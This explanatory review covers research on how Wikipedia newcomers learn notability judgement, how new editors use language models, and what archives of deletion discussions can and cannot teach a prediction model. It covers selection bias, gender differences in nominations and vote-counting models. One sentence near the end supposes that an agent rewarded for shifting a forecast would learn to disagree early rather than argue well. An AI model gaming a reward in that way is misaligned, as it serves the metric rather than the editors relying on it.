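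They also used the random invitations to estimate the effect of playing. Comparing players with everyone else would have been misleading, because keen newcomers are more likely to accept an invitation and would probably have edited more anyway. The method assumes that an invitation can affect someone's editing only by getting them to play. For example, if 22% of those invited play, and the invited group makes one more edit per person than the uninvited group, then playing caused about 4.5 extra edits per player (1 ÷ 0.22). In the trial, there was no clear difference between the two groups, and the estimated effects of playing were not distinguishable from zero either.

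Narayan and colleagues believe the trial was big enough to rule out all but a very small effect. I am a little less sure, because the uninvited group was small and the number of edits varied widely, with a median of six and a maximum of 5,282.

The Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* suggests several reasons for the result. A cheerful tutorial may not make up for harsh messages from veterans and bots. People may have enjoyed the game but not editing, which draws on different motives. Those who chose to play might also have edited in much the same way without it.

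The trial provides little evidence about whether teaching notability would work, because the tutorial did not really teach it. None of the seven missions was devoted to notability, and players practised by helping fictional editors create an article about the Earth, a subject whose notability is not in doubt.

Unlike an archive, a mentor can start newcomers on easy cases and correct a misunderstanding before the next task depends on it. The largest mentoring programme is Wiki Education, in which university students write for Wikipedia as coursework. They typically complete training modules and small exercises before a major rewrite, and each class has a staff member to help with questions.

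Li and colleagues compared 16,819 students from 770 classes in 2015 and 2016 with two groups of ordinary new editors, each as large as the student group. Editors in the first group had registered within five days of a matching student, and those in the second within five days of the end of the student's course, when the student was no longer working for a grade. The students did more work, improved articles more, and were twice as likely to still be editing a year after their class ended. Classes that encouraged group work produced better articles than those in which students worked alone.

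This was not a randomised trial. Li and colleagues argue that most students choose a course for its topic, without knowing that it involves Wikipedia, so they should if anything be less keen on editing than people who register on their own. But many ordinary accounts belong to people who want to make one correction and leave. In a 2009 study that Li and colleagues cite, 60% of new editors made no edits after their first day. Even at twice the rate of such a group, few students may stay.

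Learning in a class may also weaken established editors' influence on newcomers. In *Effects of Collective Socialization on Newcomers' Response to Feedback in Online Communities*, Tausczik, Farzan and colleagues (2018) used a field study and two randomised experiments to test how joining as a group affects newcomers' response to feedback. Li and colleagues report that, in an experiment with paid online workers, those who joined as a group were more resistant to feedback from established editors. Students might therefore come to agree with their classmates about what makes a good article but still disagree with the people who decide whether to keep it.

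### Whether newcomers come to judge as veterans do

These studies mostly measure whether newcomers stay and how much they edit. None asked newcomers which subjects deserve articles and then checked whether their answers moved closer to those of experienced editors.

A few of the measures come close to this. If other editors leave a newcomer's words alone, the newcomer has presumably written something acceptable, but the Wikipedia Adventure had no effect on whether editors did so. Geiger and colleagues checked whether people received another warning within 72 hours of reading their message, and the wording of the message had no effect on that either.

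Li and colleagues measured article quality with a machine-learning model trained on human ratings, which run from "Stub" to "Featured Article". These ratings describe how good an article is, not whether its subject is notable.

Retention is an especially poor substitute for agreement, because people who disagree with a community tend to leave it. Suppose half of 100 newcomers already share the veterans' view of sources. If ten of that half stay and only two of the others do, the share of newcomers who agree with the veterans rises from 50% to 83%, although nobody has changed their mind. Bryant and colleagues' nine editors may have learned the community's standards or liked them from the start.

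A better test would give newcomers the same set of draft articles when they join and again some months later, and compare their verdicts with those of a panel of veterans. It would have to include newcomers who had quit. Researchers could also follow people's votes in the deletion archive from their first vote, but rising agreement with the outcomes would be ambiguous, because an editor can learn to vote late, once the result is obvious, or to avoid difficult discussions.

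The archive of deletion debates may contain too few newcomers to show how they learn the community's judgement. In *Participation in Wikipedia's Article Deletion Processes* (2011), Geiger and Ford found that 74% of deletion debates had no newcomers in them. In most debates, then, no newcomers practise making the decision, and veterans have no chance to correct them.

When newcomers do take part, they often argue badly. In *Arguments about Deletion* (2013), Schneider and colleagues studied 72 debates and found that novices misused policy, while experts relied on stock phrases. The experts' habit may help explain the novices' mistakes. Regulars know what sort of source a stock phrase rules out, but a novice who copies the phrase without that knowledge will eventually misapply it.

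### Newcomers who start with a language model

Newcomers used to begin with small fixes partly because writing a whole article was hard. Language models remove much of that difficulty. For *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 editors who had used language models in their work. Their experience ranged from about ten edits to more than 159,000.

The experienced editors generally benefited from using models. They used them to tidy prose, translate, fix code and find gaps in articles, and then checked and rewrote the results. When ChatGPT suggested a section on a vegetable hybrid that an article did not mention, one editor confirmed the facts and added it. Another received praise for copyediting that ChatGPT had done. These editors could also recognise faults common in machine-written drafts, such as promotional language, invented references and citations to commercial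 websites built to attract clicks.

An editor with 20 years' experience said "I know what's allowed and not allowed quickly", but expected a new user with the same tool to "accept, accept, accept". One of the newcomers said they had read the model's text several times without being able to tell which parts Wikipedia would want, and saw what was wrong only after another editor pointed it out.

Other editors quickly rejected such work. The participant with about ten edits submitted a draft article and immediately got a message saying it looked machine-written and the community did not want that kind of material. Other participants removed their text or heard that it was promotional. Experienced editors who used models mostly went unnoticed, though one was furious at a false accusation.

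Zhou and colleagues conclude that language models disrupt legitimate peripheral participation. Newcomers can now produce a complete article on their first day, but they still have to decide whether its sources are good enough and its subject is notable. They have not yet done the smaller tasks through which earlier editors learned to make these judgements.

Feedback may also teach newcomers less when they rely on a model. When an editor rejects a source that a newcomer chose, the newcomer learns that their reason for choosing it was wrong. If a model chose the source, the newcomer may not have had a reason of their own that the feedback could correct. People can still learn this way, as the newcomer who finally saw what was wrong with the model's text did, but that newcomer needed another person to take the time to explain.

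Newcomers learn some things from models. One participant, who otherwise had to pay to travel to a library, asked a model how to start an article and learned that the article would need "citations, notability and other things". That summary of the written rules is accurate but leaves out how editors apply them.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is, or whether people who begin with a model end up with worse judgement than those who begin by correcting punctuation. All 16 participants had chosen to use language models, and Zhou and colleagues did not follow anyone over time. They also concede that some newcomers might have started with a whole article even without a model.

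Their main proposal is that a model should guide newcomers through the work in steps. If a newcomer asked for a Wikipedia article, the model would first ask which sources they would consider using. The newcomer would then have to choose, and an experienced editor could tell them whether they had chosen well.

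## What the record of deletion discussions contains, and whose judgement it holds

An AI agent will often have to work without an experienced editor to correct it. The nearest substitute is the archive of past deletion discussions. *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) counts 513,712 of them on English Wikipedia up to November 2023. Researchers have turned parts of this archive into datasets that a model can train on. These datasets record what some editors decided about some pages, and neither the editors nor the pages are typical of Wikipedia.

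### What researchers have collected

Mayfield and Black extracted 402,440 discussions, dating from 2005 to 2018, from a copy of Wikipedia's database. They excluded 20,669 in which no administrator had declared an outcome and 12,179 in which nobody had voted after the nomination. Of the remaining 369,592, 63.9% ended in Delete, 20.7% in Keep, 6.0% in a redirect and 3.2% in a merger. The rest went into a mixed category.

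Editors format the discussions so consistently that a program could label them without anyone having to read them. The program looks for a heading such as "The result was" and stores the next words as the outcome. It treats a signed line that opens with a bold phrase as a vote and any other signed line as a comment. It discards unsigned lines.

One record covers a 2008 discussion of an article on a man named Raymond Daniels. It contains the title, an identification number for each participant, and the time and text of each contribution. One editor voted Keep, arguing that Daniels was verifiable and notable, "as proven by the reliable sources cited in the article". The record also gives the vote a standardised label, "keep", and lists the names of the three rules it linked to. About two hours later the closer declared the result a Keep, citing the Snowball Clause.

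For their own analysis, Mayfield and Black reduced all outcomes to two, Keep and Delete. Mergers and redirects count as Delete because the page stops existing as a separate article. Nearly everything else counts as Keep, including withdrawn nominations and discussions that ended without consensus. They also released a version with five labels and the original wording, so later researchers don't have to accept this simplification.

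Kaffee, Arora and Augenstein (2023), in *Why Should This Article Be Deleted?*, focused on the reasons editors give. Each record is a single comment with the page title, the commenter's stance (keep, delete, merge or comment) and one policy. The data run to 2022 and contain about 438,000 comments in English, 8,600 in German and 930 in Turkish. They identified the policy from the first link to a Wikipedia rule page in each comment, then deleted the link from the text so that a model could not simply copy it.

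The dataset labels each comment with the policy it links to, which may not be the editor's main reason. One editor calls a page "blatant advertising", links to the notability guideline and adds that the whole article reads like an advertisement. The comment is labelled as notability, though most of it is about how the page is written. Kaffee and colleagues had a person familiar with English Wikipedia guess the missing labels for 100 comments. The guesses matched the editor's stance 88% of the time and the policy 55% of the time. With 94 policies to choose from, 55% is far better than chance, but it suggests that editors with the same complaint often cite different rules.

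Kaffee and colleagues also merged the notability guidelines for particular subjects, such as music, into the general one. This gave them fewer, larger categories but removed a distinction that an agent would need, since votes citing narrow guidelines were especially successful in Mayfield and Black's corpus.

For the newest collection, described in *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!* (2025), Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke gathered about 379,000 discussions in English, Spanish and Greek. They used *WiDe-analysis* (2024), a toolkit that can build a cleaned dataset for any period a researcher chooses. But 355,428 of the discussions are about items in Wikidata, a sister project that stores facts as structured data, rather than Wikipedia articles. In one example, an editor wants an item removed because it has no description and looks like vandalism, which has nothing to do with notability.

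English Wikipedia contributes 18,528 discussions, Spanish Wikipedia 3,274 and Greek Wikipedia 392. Wikiquote and Wikinews, which collect quotations and news reports, together add fewer than 800. The collection covers 2021 to 2024 for the busier sites. The English part is probably incomplete even for those years, because Huq and Ciampaglia's count of discussions up to late 2023 exceeds Mayfield and Black's count up to 2018 by more than 100,000.

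The English part does have two advantages for studying notability. It postdates the 2017 decision on schools, and it distinguishes eight outcomes, so "no consensus" and "withdrawn" aren't counted as Keep. For stance and policy, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke reused the comments from Kaffee and colleagues, keeping only the ten most common policies, so a model that does well on these tasks in both datasets has been tested on largely the same comments.

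### What the record leaves out

The editor who voted to keep the article on Raymond Daniels relied on its sources, but the record includes neither the article nor the sources. A model can learn from the record that editors say "reliable sources" when they want to keep a page, but not what made these sources reliable.

Adding the missing articles is difficult. Researchers can find the version that voters read in the public edit history of a page that survived, but only administrators can see the text of a deleted page. Huq and Ciampaglia recovered the creation dates of deleted biographies from a database table, but these dates help little in judging notability. Anyone training a model on articles and verdicts together will therefore find accepted articles much easier to collect than rejected ones.

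The record also doesn't include the voters' searches. A nominator who writes "found nothing in Google News" reports only the result of perhaps ten minutes' reading. Someone who repeats the search years later may find different pages, or find that the pages the voters saw are gone.

Even the rules that voters had in mind are often missing from the data. Mayfield and Black's program recognises 2,111 shortcuts, such as "NBIO" for the guideline on biographies, but only when editors link them. Kaffee and colleagues found that 20% of English comments and 2% of German and Turkish ones cited a policy, and their dataset includes only those comments. People who cite rules are probably more experienced than those who don't, and may also argue differently.

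Editors make some decisions about notability outside deletion discussions, so the record doesn't include them. When Donna Strickland won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2018, Wikipedia had no article about her. Huq and Ciampaglia recount that some editors had drafted one, but it was never published because Strickland had not seemed notable enough. This famous mistake happened before there was an article to nominate for deletion. Speedy and proposed deletions also bypass discussion, and they remove many of the articles that most clearly fail Wikipedia's standards.

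Deletion discussions also leave out most of the subjects that most clearly deserve articles, such as France, because nobody nominates them. Of the 1,975,779 biographies in Huq and Ciampaglia's data, editors had nominated 84,366 for deletion, or about 4%. The true share is somewhat higher, because the data omit some deleted biographies. Still, a model trained on deletion discussions would learn almost entirely from pages that somebody had doubted but no administrator had thought bad enough to delete on sight.

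### How nominated pages can mislead a model

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Wikipedia has 10,000 short biographies of local politicians and 10,000 short articles on software companies, and that we could know what editors would decide if they discussed every one.

| Invented figures | Politicians | Companies |
|---|---:|---:|
| All pages | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pages that editors would delete if they discussed them all | 1,000 (10%) | 5,000 (50%) |
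| Weak pages that somebody nominates | 600 | 3,000 |
| Sound pages that somebody nominates | 200 | 1,000 |
| Deleted share of nominated pages | 75% | 75% |
| Share of the remaining pages that editors would delete | 4% | 33% |

Editors nominate 60% of the weak pages about companies for deletion, and the same share of the weak pages about politicians. But they are much more suspicious of companies, and nominate 20% of the sound company pages, compared with about 2% of the sound politician pages.

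A model trained on the discussions, with a page's group as its only input, will predict a 75% chance of deletion for every page. This is exactly right for nominated pages. But if somebody uses the model to review all the politicians, it will recommend deleting 10,000 biographies, 9,000 of which editors would want to keep.

Subtracting a fixed amount from each prediction would not solve the problem, because the model also misses the difference between the groups. Nominators were suspicious of companies and nominated enough sound company pages to hide that difference. A real model would use more information than a page's group, but the same thing can happen with any feature that affects which pages get nominated.

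A researcher who knew the nomination rates could correct this bias. Each sound politician article in the archive represents 45 on Wikipedia (9,000 ÷ 200), and each weak one represents 1.67 (1,000 ÷ 600). Weighting the articles this way gives the correct deletion rate of 10%. But nobody can work out the nomination rates from the archive, because pages that were never discussed have no verdict.

One alternative is to label as Keep every page that has never been nominated for deletion. In the example, that would mislabel about 4% of the remaining politicians, which might be tolerable, but also a third of the remaining companies. It would be better to ask experienced editors to judge a random sample of ordinary pages as they would in a discussion. None of the three datasets includes such verdicts, but a few hundred would at least show how far off a model's predictions were.

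### Whether the outcome is a sound label

Even for nominated pages, the recorded outcome may be a poor guide to whether the subject was notable. Closers are supposed to weigh arguments, but Mayfield and Black found that they sided with the majority in 94.8% of discussions that did not end in a tie. Ties made up 7.6% of discussions, and closers resolved two-thirds of them as Delete. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who took part, and usually few people did. The average discussion had 6.9 votes in 2006, but only 4.3 over the last ten years of the corpus.

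The label also doesn't show how close the discussion was. A unanimous Delete and a Delete by four votes to three look the same in the data, though one more participant might have changed the second result. Keep is the more mixed of the two labels. Big Think's *Weeding Out on Wikipedia* quotes a visualisation project that found deletions to be fairly unanimous, while many Keep decisions came from discussions that had leaned towards deletion. In some of those discussions, the closer may have found the arguments for keeping the article stronger. In others, the article may have survived by default because there was no consensus.

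In *The Effects of Group Composition on Decision Quality in a Social Production Community* (2010), Shyong Lam, Jawed Karim and John Riedl looked for a way to tell good decisions from bad ones in about 158,000 deletion discussions from 2005 to 2009. According to Mayfield and Black, Lam and his colleagues counted a deletion as a poor decision if somebody later re-created the article, and a Keep as poor if a later nomination led to deletion.

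On this measure, larger groups made better decisions, and so did groups that mixed newer and more experienced editors, but groups made up mostly of newcomers did not. Recruiting people to take part tilted the group towards one side but did not make its decisions worse. A biased administrator could lower the quality of a decision.

Recent discussions reflect current standards more closely than older ones do, but fewer people took part in them. Given the result on group size, their outcomes may be less dependable.

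Lam, Karim and Riedl's measure also has weaknesses. An editor may re-create a page because the subject has since become notable, in which case the deletion was right at the time. Mayfield and Black mention a Canadian magician whose article was deleted with almost no opposition, and who now has a new one with additional content. A wrong decision about an obscure subject may never be reversed, because nobody cares enough to challenge it. Editors may also hesitate to reopen a question that many people have already discussed, which would make large groups' decisions look better than they were.

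The measure does capture whether a decision lasted, which is useful for predicting what editors will accept. Reversals appear to be common. Among 87,873 nominated biographies, Huq and Ciampaglia found 28,244 whose pages had a creation date later than their nomination, which they took to mean that somebody had re-created them after a deletion. Some of these pages may be about different people with the same name, since the matching relied partly on titles.

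The article on Clarice Phelps, a nuclear scientist whom Huq and Ciampaglia describe as the first African American woman to help discover a chemical element, was removed and restored three times. A dataset could label her notable or not notable depending on when it was collected. Recording each verdict with its date and the sources available then would be more accurate, but the datasets contain only the date.

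### Who casts the votes

Mayfield and Black's corpus includes more than 161,000 editors, but 1,218 of them, fewer than one in a hundred, made half of all the contributions. 77% of editors contributed fewer than five times each and together made less than 6% of the contributions. The most common pattern was to take part in only one discussion.

In a 2011 study of about 120,000 deletion discussions, Geiger and Ford found that article creators took part in fewer than a fifth of the discussions about their own articles. A model trained on the archive would therefore learn much more from people who regularly judge articles than from people who write them.

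This concentration partly helps an agent that has to predict outcomes, because the same regulars will probably vote on the next page, and the voting habits of a thousand people are easier to learn than those of a hundred thousand. It is a problem if the goal is to learn what Wikipedia's editors in general think, because most editors never vote.

One person can make most deletion decisions without slanting the outcomes. *Who Decides What Stays and Why?* examined 47,030 cases on Chinese Wikipedia from 2020 to 2024 and found that in one year a single closer made 89.9% of the substantive decisions. Editors who write in traditional characters, as people do in Taiwan and Hong Kong, outnumbered those who write in simplified ones, even though about 45 times as many people worldwide use simplified characters. Yet deletion outcomes did not consistently favour either group. A model trained on that year's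 decisions would still learn largely how one person reads a discussion.

Regular voters also disagree with one another in stable ways. In *Beyond Notability*, Taraborelli and Ciampaglia (2010) studied about 223,000 discussions and grouped voters by their past votes. Two clusters described the pattern well and roughly matched the deletionists and inclusionists of Wikipedia folklore. Voters tended to keep the same leaning from one discussion to the next.

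In later work, Huq and Ciampaglia divided each camp into strong and weak members and found that the mix of camps in a discussion strongly predicted how it ended. This limits what a model can learn from the page alone. Including the voters' names would help a model predict the results, but the model would then be learning about the voters rather than notability. A later section covers ways to train a model on the disagreement itself.

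### Whether voters follow one another

Taraborelli and Ciampaglia also found signs of herding. Discussions that opened with an unusually large share of one kind of vote tended to close with an unusually large share of the same kind. If later voters were copying earlier ones, eight votes might represent only two or three independent judgements.

Mayfield and Black found the same pattern in their larger corpus. Overall, 20.7% of discussions ended in Keep and 63.9% in deletion. When the first vote was a Keep, 62.2% ended in Keep, and when it was a Delete, 84.5% ended in deletion.

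They point out, however, that the pattern would appear even if nobody copied anyone. A page about a clearly notable subject attracts Keep votes both early and late because it deserves them. Telling the two explanations apart requires an independent measure of how good the page was, but the data doesn't include the articles.

Wang (2023) tried another approach on the same corpus in *Social and Language Influence in Wikipedia Articles for Deletion Debates*. If people follow the crowd, each new vote should be more likely to match the current majority as that majority grows. The preliminary results were mixed, and longer discussions showed some sign of the opposite, which Wang calls "anti-herding".

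Late dissent isn't strong evidence that voters like to be contrary. Discussions often become long because people disagree, so a sample of long discussions will contain a lot of late dissent anyway. Wang proposes a laboratory experiment in which different people read altered versions of the same discussion. Varying the order of the votes, or hiding them, would test herding much more directly than any further analysis of the archive.

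### A standard that moved

In 2006, 64.1% of all votes in deletion discussions were for Delete. The share had fallen to 47.0% by 2013 and recovered only modestly afterwards. A model trained on the whole period would average over these changes.

Editors may have become more generous, but the fall in Delete votes could also have other causes. In 2006 Wikipedia was growing very fast, and many of the pages that reached the forum may have been hopeless. If more of those later went through speedy or proposed deletion, the pages left for discussion would have been better on average, and the same voters with the same standards would have cast fewer Delete votes. Strict voters may also have left Wikipedia faster than generous ones. Mayfield and Black connect the fall with the decline in activity on the site but don't separate these possible causes.

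Comparing votes on similar pages from different years would help show whether editors' standards changed. For example, if editors voted differently in 2006 and 2013 on biographies with the same sort of sourcing, that would suggest a change. Making this comparison also requires the articles themselves.

Voters also went from mostly giving opinions in their own words to increasingly linking to rules. In the early years there were more than ten votes for every citation of a rule, but by 2018 there were almost as many citations as votes. A model that learned to look for citations could do well on recent discussions and badly on old ones, even if the underlying standard had not changed.

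### Gender and the decision to nominate

The most thorough research on whether editors apply notability evenly concerns biographies of women. In *Ms. Categorized* (2021), the sociologist Francesca Tripodi analysed 22,174 biographies that editors had nominated for deletion between 2017 and early 2020. Women were the subjects of about 25% of the nominated biographies but only 17% to 18% of all biographies. After discussion, editors kept about 25% of the women's biographies and 17% of the men's. Tripodi argued that editors were mistaking notable women for non-notable ones.

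Tripodi's data did not show how long each article had existed before somebody nominated it for deletion. This matters because new articles are shorter and attract more scrutiny, and volunteers had recently added many biographies of women. Huq and Ciampaglia addressed this with survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. They treated an article as surviving until somebody nominated it.

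Their model multiplies a baseline nomination rate for articles of a given age by *e* to the power of a coefficient for each characteristic of the subject. The coefficient for women was 0.23, and *e* to the power of 0.23 is about 1.26. So, among articles of the same age that nobody had yet nominated, editors nominated articles about women at a rate about 26% higher than articles about men. The model also accounted for whether the subject was living, recently dead or historical, and for how old Wikipedia was when the article began.

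Editors nominated biographies of historical figures for deletion at a rate about 80% lower than biographies of living people, but the gap between women and men was wider among historical figures. By November 2023, editors had nominated only 5.5% of the women's biographies in the dataset and 4.0% of the men's.

These biographies are also a real example of the selection problem. Huq and Ciampaglia's counts imply that deletion discussions removed about 2.4% of all the women's biographies and 2.0% of all the men's. The rate was slightly higher for women because a larger share of their biographies was nominated. Among nominated biographies, however, 45.9% of women's were deleted, compared with 52.4% of men's, so a model trained on deletion discussions could wrongly learn that women's biographies are less likely to be deleted overall.

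The reason editors nominate women's biographies for deletion sooner is less clear. They may hold women to a higher standard. Huq and Ciampaglia cite a study by Lemieux and colleagues, which found that female academics with high media coverage were more likely to have their articles deleted as "too soon", while male academics were not. But the study measured coverage through search engines, and many search results can include very few sources that editors would accept.

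If women's biographies start out shorter or worse sourced, that may explain some of the 26%, because Huq and Ciampaglia's model does not include an article's length or the quality of its sources. The drive to write more biographies of women cannot be the whole explanation, because the best-known campaign, Women in Red, began in 2015, and women have faced the higher nomination rate since about 2006.

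Another possibility is that editors apply the same test to men and women. Newspapers and historians have written less about women, so a guideline based on coverage will carry that imbalance into Wikipedia even if every editor is fair. This could explain why nominators find more to doubt in women's biographies. It does not easily explain why other editors then keep more of them, since thin coverage should also count against a subject in the discussion.

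The higher survival rate fits better with nominators being too quick to challenge articles about women, but it could also reflect volunteers' efforts to save those articles. Tripodi observed that volunteers who write about women spend considerable time defending the articles. If they find good sources that the nominator missed, the subject was notable all along and the nomination was a mistake, but if they mainly add votes, the survival rate is weaker evidence of notability.

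A study by Worku and colleagues found no systematic bias in deletion decisions on topics that interest men and women. This does not contradict the other results, because the study looked at what happened after nomination, and the clearest disadvantage for women comes before it. An AI agent trained to nominate pages as editors do would therefore probably copy their readiness to doubt that women deserve articles, while one trained on the final decisions would copy some of the correction made after nomination.

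In one respect, the final decisions look worse for women. When editors merged or redirected a woman's biography, they sent it to an article about a man about 20% of the time, but they sent men's biographies to an article about a woman less than 2% of the time. Huq and Ciampaglia randomly shuffled the destinations a thousand times and found that the larger number of articles about men on Wikipedia could not account for the difference.

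They suggest that articles often present women as the partners or relatives of notable men. Merging a woman's article into a man's biography may still be right under the guideline if independent sources discuss her only in connection with him. Mayfield and Black's two-way labels can't be used to investigate these mergers, because they record them as Delete.

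## Predicting the outcome from the discussion

The archive contains nearly everything editors said about the articles, along with each closer's decision, but not the articles themselves. Outcome prediction means guessing the closer's decision from the discussion. An agent with a new draft has a harder job, because nobody has yet searched for sources or offered an opinion. So a model that can't predict the decision from a finished discussion has little chance of predicting it before the discussion starts.

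### A forecasting model from 2019

Mayfield and Black (2019), in *Stance Classification, Outcome Prediction, and Impact Assessment*, built a simple model to predict the outcome from the discussion, and later used it to study how editors cite rules. Language models have improved greatly since then, so its scores are out of date, but the way it works still shows what a model can get right without judging notability.

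The model turns each nomination, vote and comment into a vector, a list of numbers. The best version used BERT, a language model from 2018, to produce 768 numbers for each text. Texts with similar wording and meaning tend to get similar numbers. Before this step, Mayfield and Black removed everything in bold, which researchers call masking, so that the model could not use the "Keep" or "Delete" that voters write to state their preference.

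The next step combines these vectors into one for the whole discussion. The model divides each text's vector by the natural logarithm of the text's length in words, then averages the results over the *N* contributions:

discussion vector = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ [text vector ÷ ln(text length)]

The divisor is about 2.3 for a ten-word comment and 4.6 for a hundred-word one, so the longer comment's numbers count half as much.

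Logistic regression then turns the discussion vector into a probability of deletion. In training, it learns a weight for each of the vector's 768 numbers. To make a prediction, it multiplies each number by its weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a total *z*. The probability is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*z*), so a total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 2 gives 88%. The model has only two possible outcomes, Keep and Delete.

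Mayfield and Black used about 20,000 discussions, a random 5% of their corpus. In early trials, twenty times as much data had raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. They split the discussions into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine.

### How often the model was right

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the closer's decision. It can make a model look better than it is when one outcome is much more common than the other. Closers chose Delete in 74.0% of these discussions, so a program that always answered Delete would be 74.0% accurate.

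Cohen's kappa corrects for this. A model that predicted Delete at random 74% of the time, as often as closers choose it, would agree with the closer in 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.5% of cases. Kappa is the share of the gap between 61.5% and 100% that a real model covers. For a model with 85.8% accuracy, that is (85.8 − 61.5) ÷ (100 − 61.5), or about 0.63. Always answering Delete gives a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

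| What the model used | Accuracy, full discussion | Kappa | Accuracy, partway through | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (always the commonest outcome) | 74.0% | 0.00 | 62.1% | 0.00 |
| Text, as fixed word vectors (GloVe) | 81.7% | 0.49 | 69.1% | 0.31 |
| Text, as a list of the words present | 84.2% | 0.58 | 72.4% | 0.39 |
| Text, through BERT | 85.8% | 0.62 | 73.4% | 0.41 |
| Vote counts added | 93.5% | 0.83 | 79.7% | 0.55 |

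A model given only the words that appeared, not their order, came within two points of BERT. BERT's predictions probably depended mostly on vocabulary too.

To score predictions partway through discussions, Mayfield and Black asked for a new one after every contribution. Accuracy with vote counts fell to 79.7%, partly because each contribution adds a test case, so long and contested discussions dominate the test. Always guessing the most common outcome is also less accurate on this mix. But among discussions of similar length, predictions improved steadily as more contributions arrived, so early predictions are less reliable.

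Short discussions that ended in Delete were the easiest to predict. Using vote counts, the model correctly predicted 97.3% of those with five or fewer contributions, compared with 85.3% of Keep discussions with more than ten. Most of this difference came from length, since the model correctly predicted only 85.4% of long discussions that ended in Delete.

Without the vote counts, the text model was least accurate on a different group, short Keep discussions. It was right about 71.9% of them, compared with 92.9% of short Delete discussions. The nomination may be part of the reason. If two people reply to a nominator and both want to keep the page, one of the three texts in the average is still an argument for deletion.

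### The case for just counting votes

Closers rarely overrule a majority, so counting votes is enough to predict most outcomes. This makes the jump from 85.8% to 93.5% less impressive. A rule with no machine learning could predict whatever most voters wanted, and Delete if there is a tie. It would be right in 94.8% of the discussions with a majority and 66.9% of the 7.6% that end in a tie. Its overall accuracy would be 0.924 × 94.8% + 0.076 × 66.9% = 92.7%, less than a percentage point below the best model's.

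Mayfield and Black report that using the discussion text as well as the votes made no significant difference to accuracy. They give 93.5% in both of their 2019 papers, for vote counts alone in one and for vote counts with BERT in the other.

A model that counts votes learns how Wikipedia's closers behave but nothing about notability, and it cannot be used to judge a draft that nobody has voted on.

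The text-only score of 85.8% is less promising than it seems, because voters' reasons often reveal their votes even when the votes are masked. The editor who called "Missed Call" a junk article, for example, was clearly voting to delete it. When Mayfield and Black tested whether a model could recover a masked vote from the accompanying reason, BERT was right 82.0% of the time, against 63.8% for always guessing Delete. It tended to fail on reasons with no content of their own, such as "Per all the above", and on voters who were unsure.

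The text model could therefore be guessing each vote and adding up the guesses. Its arithmetic supports this, because applying the weights to an average of vectors gives the same total as applying them to each vector and averaging the results. The model in effect scores each comment separately, as more or less favourable to deletion, and takes the mean. If one editor cites a magazine profile and another shows that the company paid for it, the second comment cannot change the first one's score. Reversing the order of the comments would also leave the final prediction unchanged.

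### Ties and overruled majorities

A better test would use discussions in which the vote count is a poor guide to the outcome. By Mayfield and Black's percentages, their corpus contains about 28,000 ties and nearly 18,000 discussions in which the closer overruled the majority. They suggest studying these cases to separate the effect of arguments from the group's general opinion of an article.

When the votes are tied, a method that only counts votes can do no better than always answering Delete, which would be right 66.9% of the time. A model that clearly beat this figure using only the comments would have to rely on something other than the vote count, such as how good the sources sounded.

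Ties lean towards Delete even though an article is supposed to stay if there is no consensus. This may be because the count leaves out nominators, who almost always want the article deleted. With the nominator included, a tie among the voters would become a majority of one for deletion.

Discussions in which the closer overruled the majority are harder to use as a test. A model that only counts votes gets all of them wrong by definition, but a model that always predicts the opposite of the majority would get all of them right and be useless on other discussions. A fair test would mix them with discussions that had the same margin but in which the closer followed the majority. The margins would have to be small, because closers almost never overruled a Delete majority of two or more votes, or a Keep majority of four or more.

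Sometimes a closer also appears to overrule the majority without disagreeing with the voters' reasoning. The closer may have discarded votes by sock puppets, or may have found no consensus, which the two-outcome scheme counts as Keep. For example, if four people voted to delete a page and three voted to keep it, a finding of no consensus would look like an overruled majority.

### How far one comment moves the forecast

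Mayfield and Black put their model to a second use, as a way to measure individual contributions. They compared its prediction just before each contribution with its prediction just after. The forecast shift is half the sum of the changes in probability, ignoring plus and minus signs:

forecast shift = ½ × Σ |new probability − old probability|

The sum runs over all possible outcomes. The factor of one half prevents double counting, because any probability one outcome gains comes from the others.

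For an invented discussion, the model's forecast starts at the overall rates, say 73% Delete and 27% Keep. The nomination moves the forecast to 80% and 20%. An editor then votes Keep and cites two good sources, which moves the forecast to 50% and 50%. Delete falls by 0.30 and Keep rises by 0.30, so the forecast shift for this vote is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30. A Delete voter replies that both sources are interviews, and the forecast returns to 70% and 30%, a shift of 0.20. A last voter writes "Delete as per nom", and the forecast moves to 71% and 29%, a shift of only 0.01.

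With the 0.07 for the nomination, these shifts add up to 0.58, even though the forecast ended two points from where it began. In their first paper, Mayfield and Black used this total, calculated from text alone, to find the most contentious discussions. The discussion of an article called "Justin Bieber on Twitter" had the highest total in the corpus. It attracted nearly 100 votes, a rewrite of the article, a deletion review and a wider debate that settled how to treat such articles. Other discussions with similar numbers of people scored low because they ended in a string of "as per nom" votes.

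A voter can thus be on the winning side without affecting the forecast. In the discussion about the Canadian magician, only the first vote shifted the forecast by more than 0.05. The predicted chance of deletion was already above 99% when the later voters arrived, yet their votes all counted as successes.

Mayfield and Black also found almost no correlation, across all the rules that editors cited, between the success rate of votes citing a rule and the average forecast shift of those votes (*r* = −0.04, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). The rule on proposed deletion for biographies of living people shows why. Keep votes that cited it came early and moved the forecast from probable deletion to roughly even, yet they were among the least successful votes in the corpus. Delete votes that cited it succeeded far more often than usual but barely moved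 the forecast, because deletion was already likely.

Citations in Delete votes mostly had high success and low shift, while those in Keep votes had higher shift and less certain success. Because of this difference, a single correlation for all the rules could show no relationship between success and shift even if the two are related within each group.

Forecast shift isn't a reliable measure of persuasiveness, because the later version of the model includes vote counts, so even a Keep vote with no reason attached moves the forecast. Mayfield and Black suggest that in long discussions it may work best as a gauge of uncertainty or dissent. An agent rewarded for shifting the forecast would probably learn to disagree early rather than to argue well.

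### Early votes and frequent commenters

A discussion that opens with a Keep vote is three times as likely as usual to end in Keep, and first Keep votes shift the model's forecast more than any others. An early Delete vote has less effect because the model already predicts deletion. The first Delete vote shifts the forecast most when it is the third contribution, by which point someone may have argued for keeping the article.

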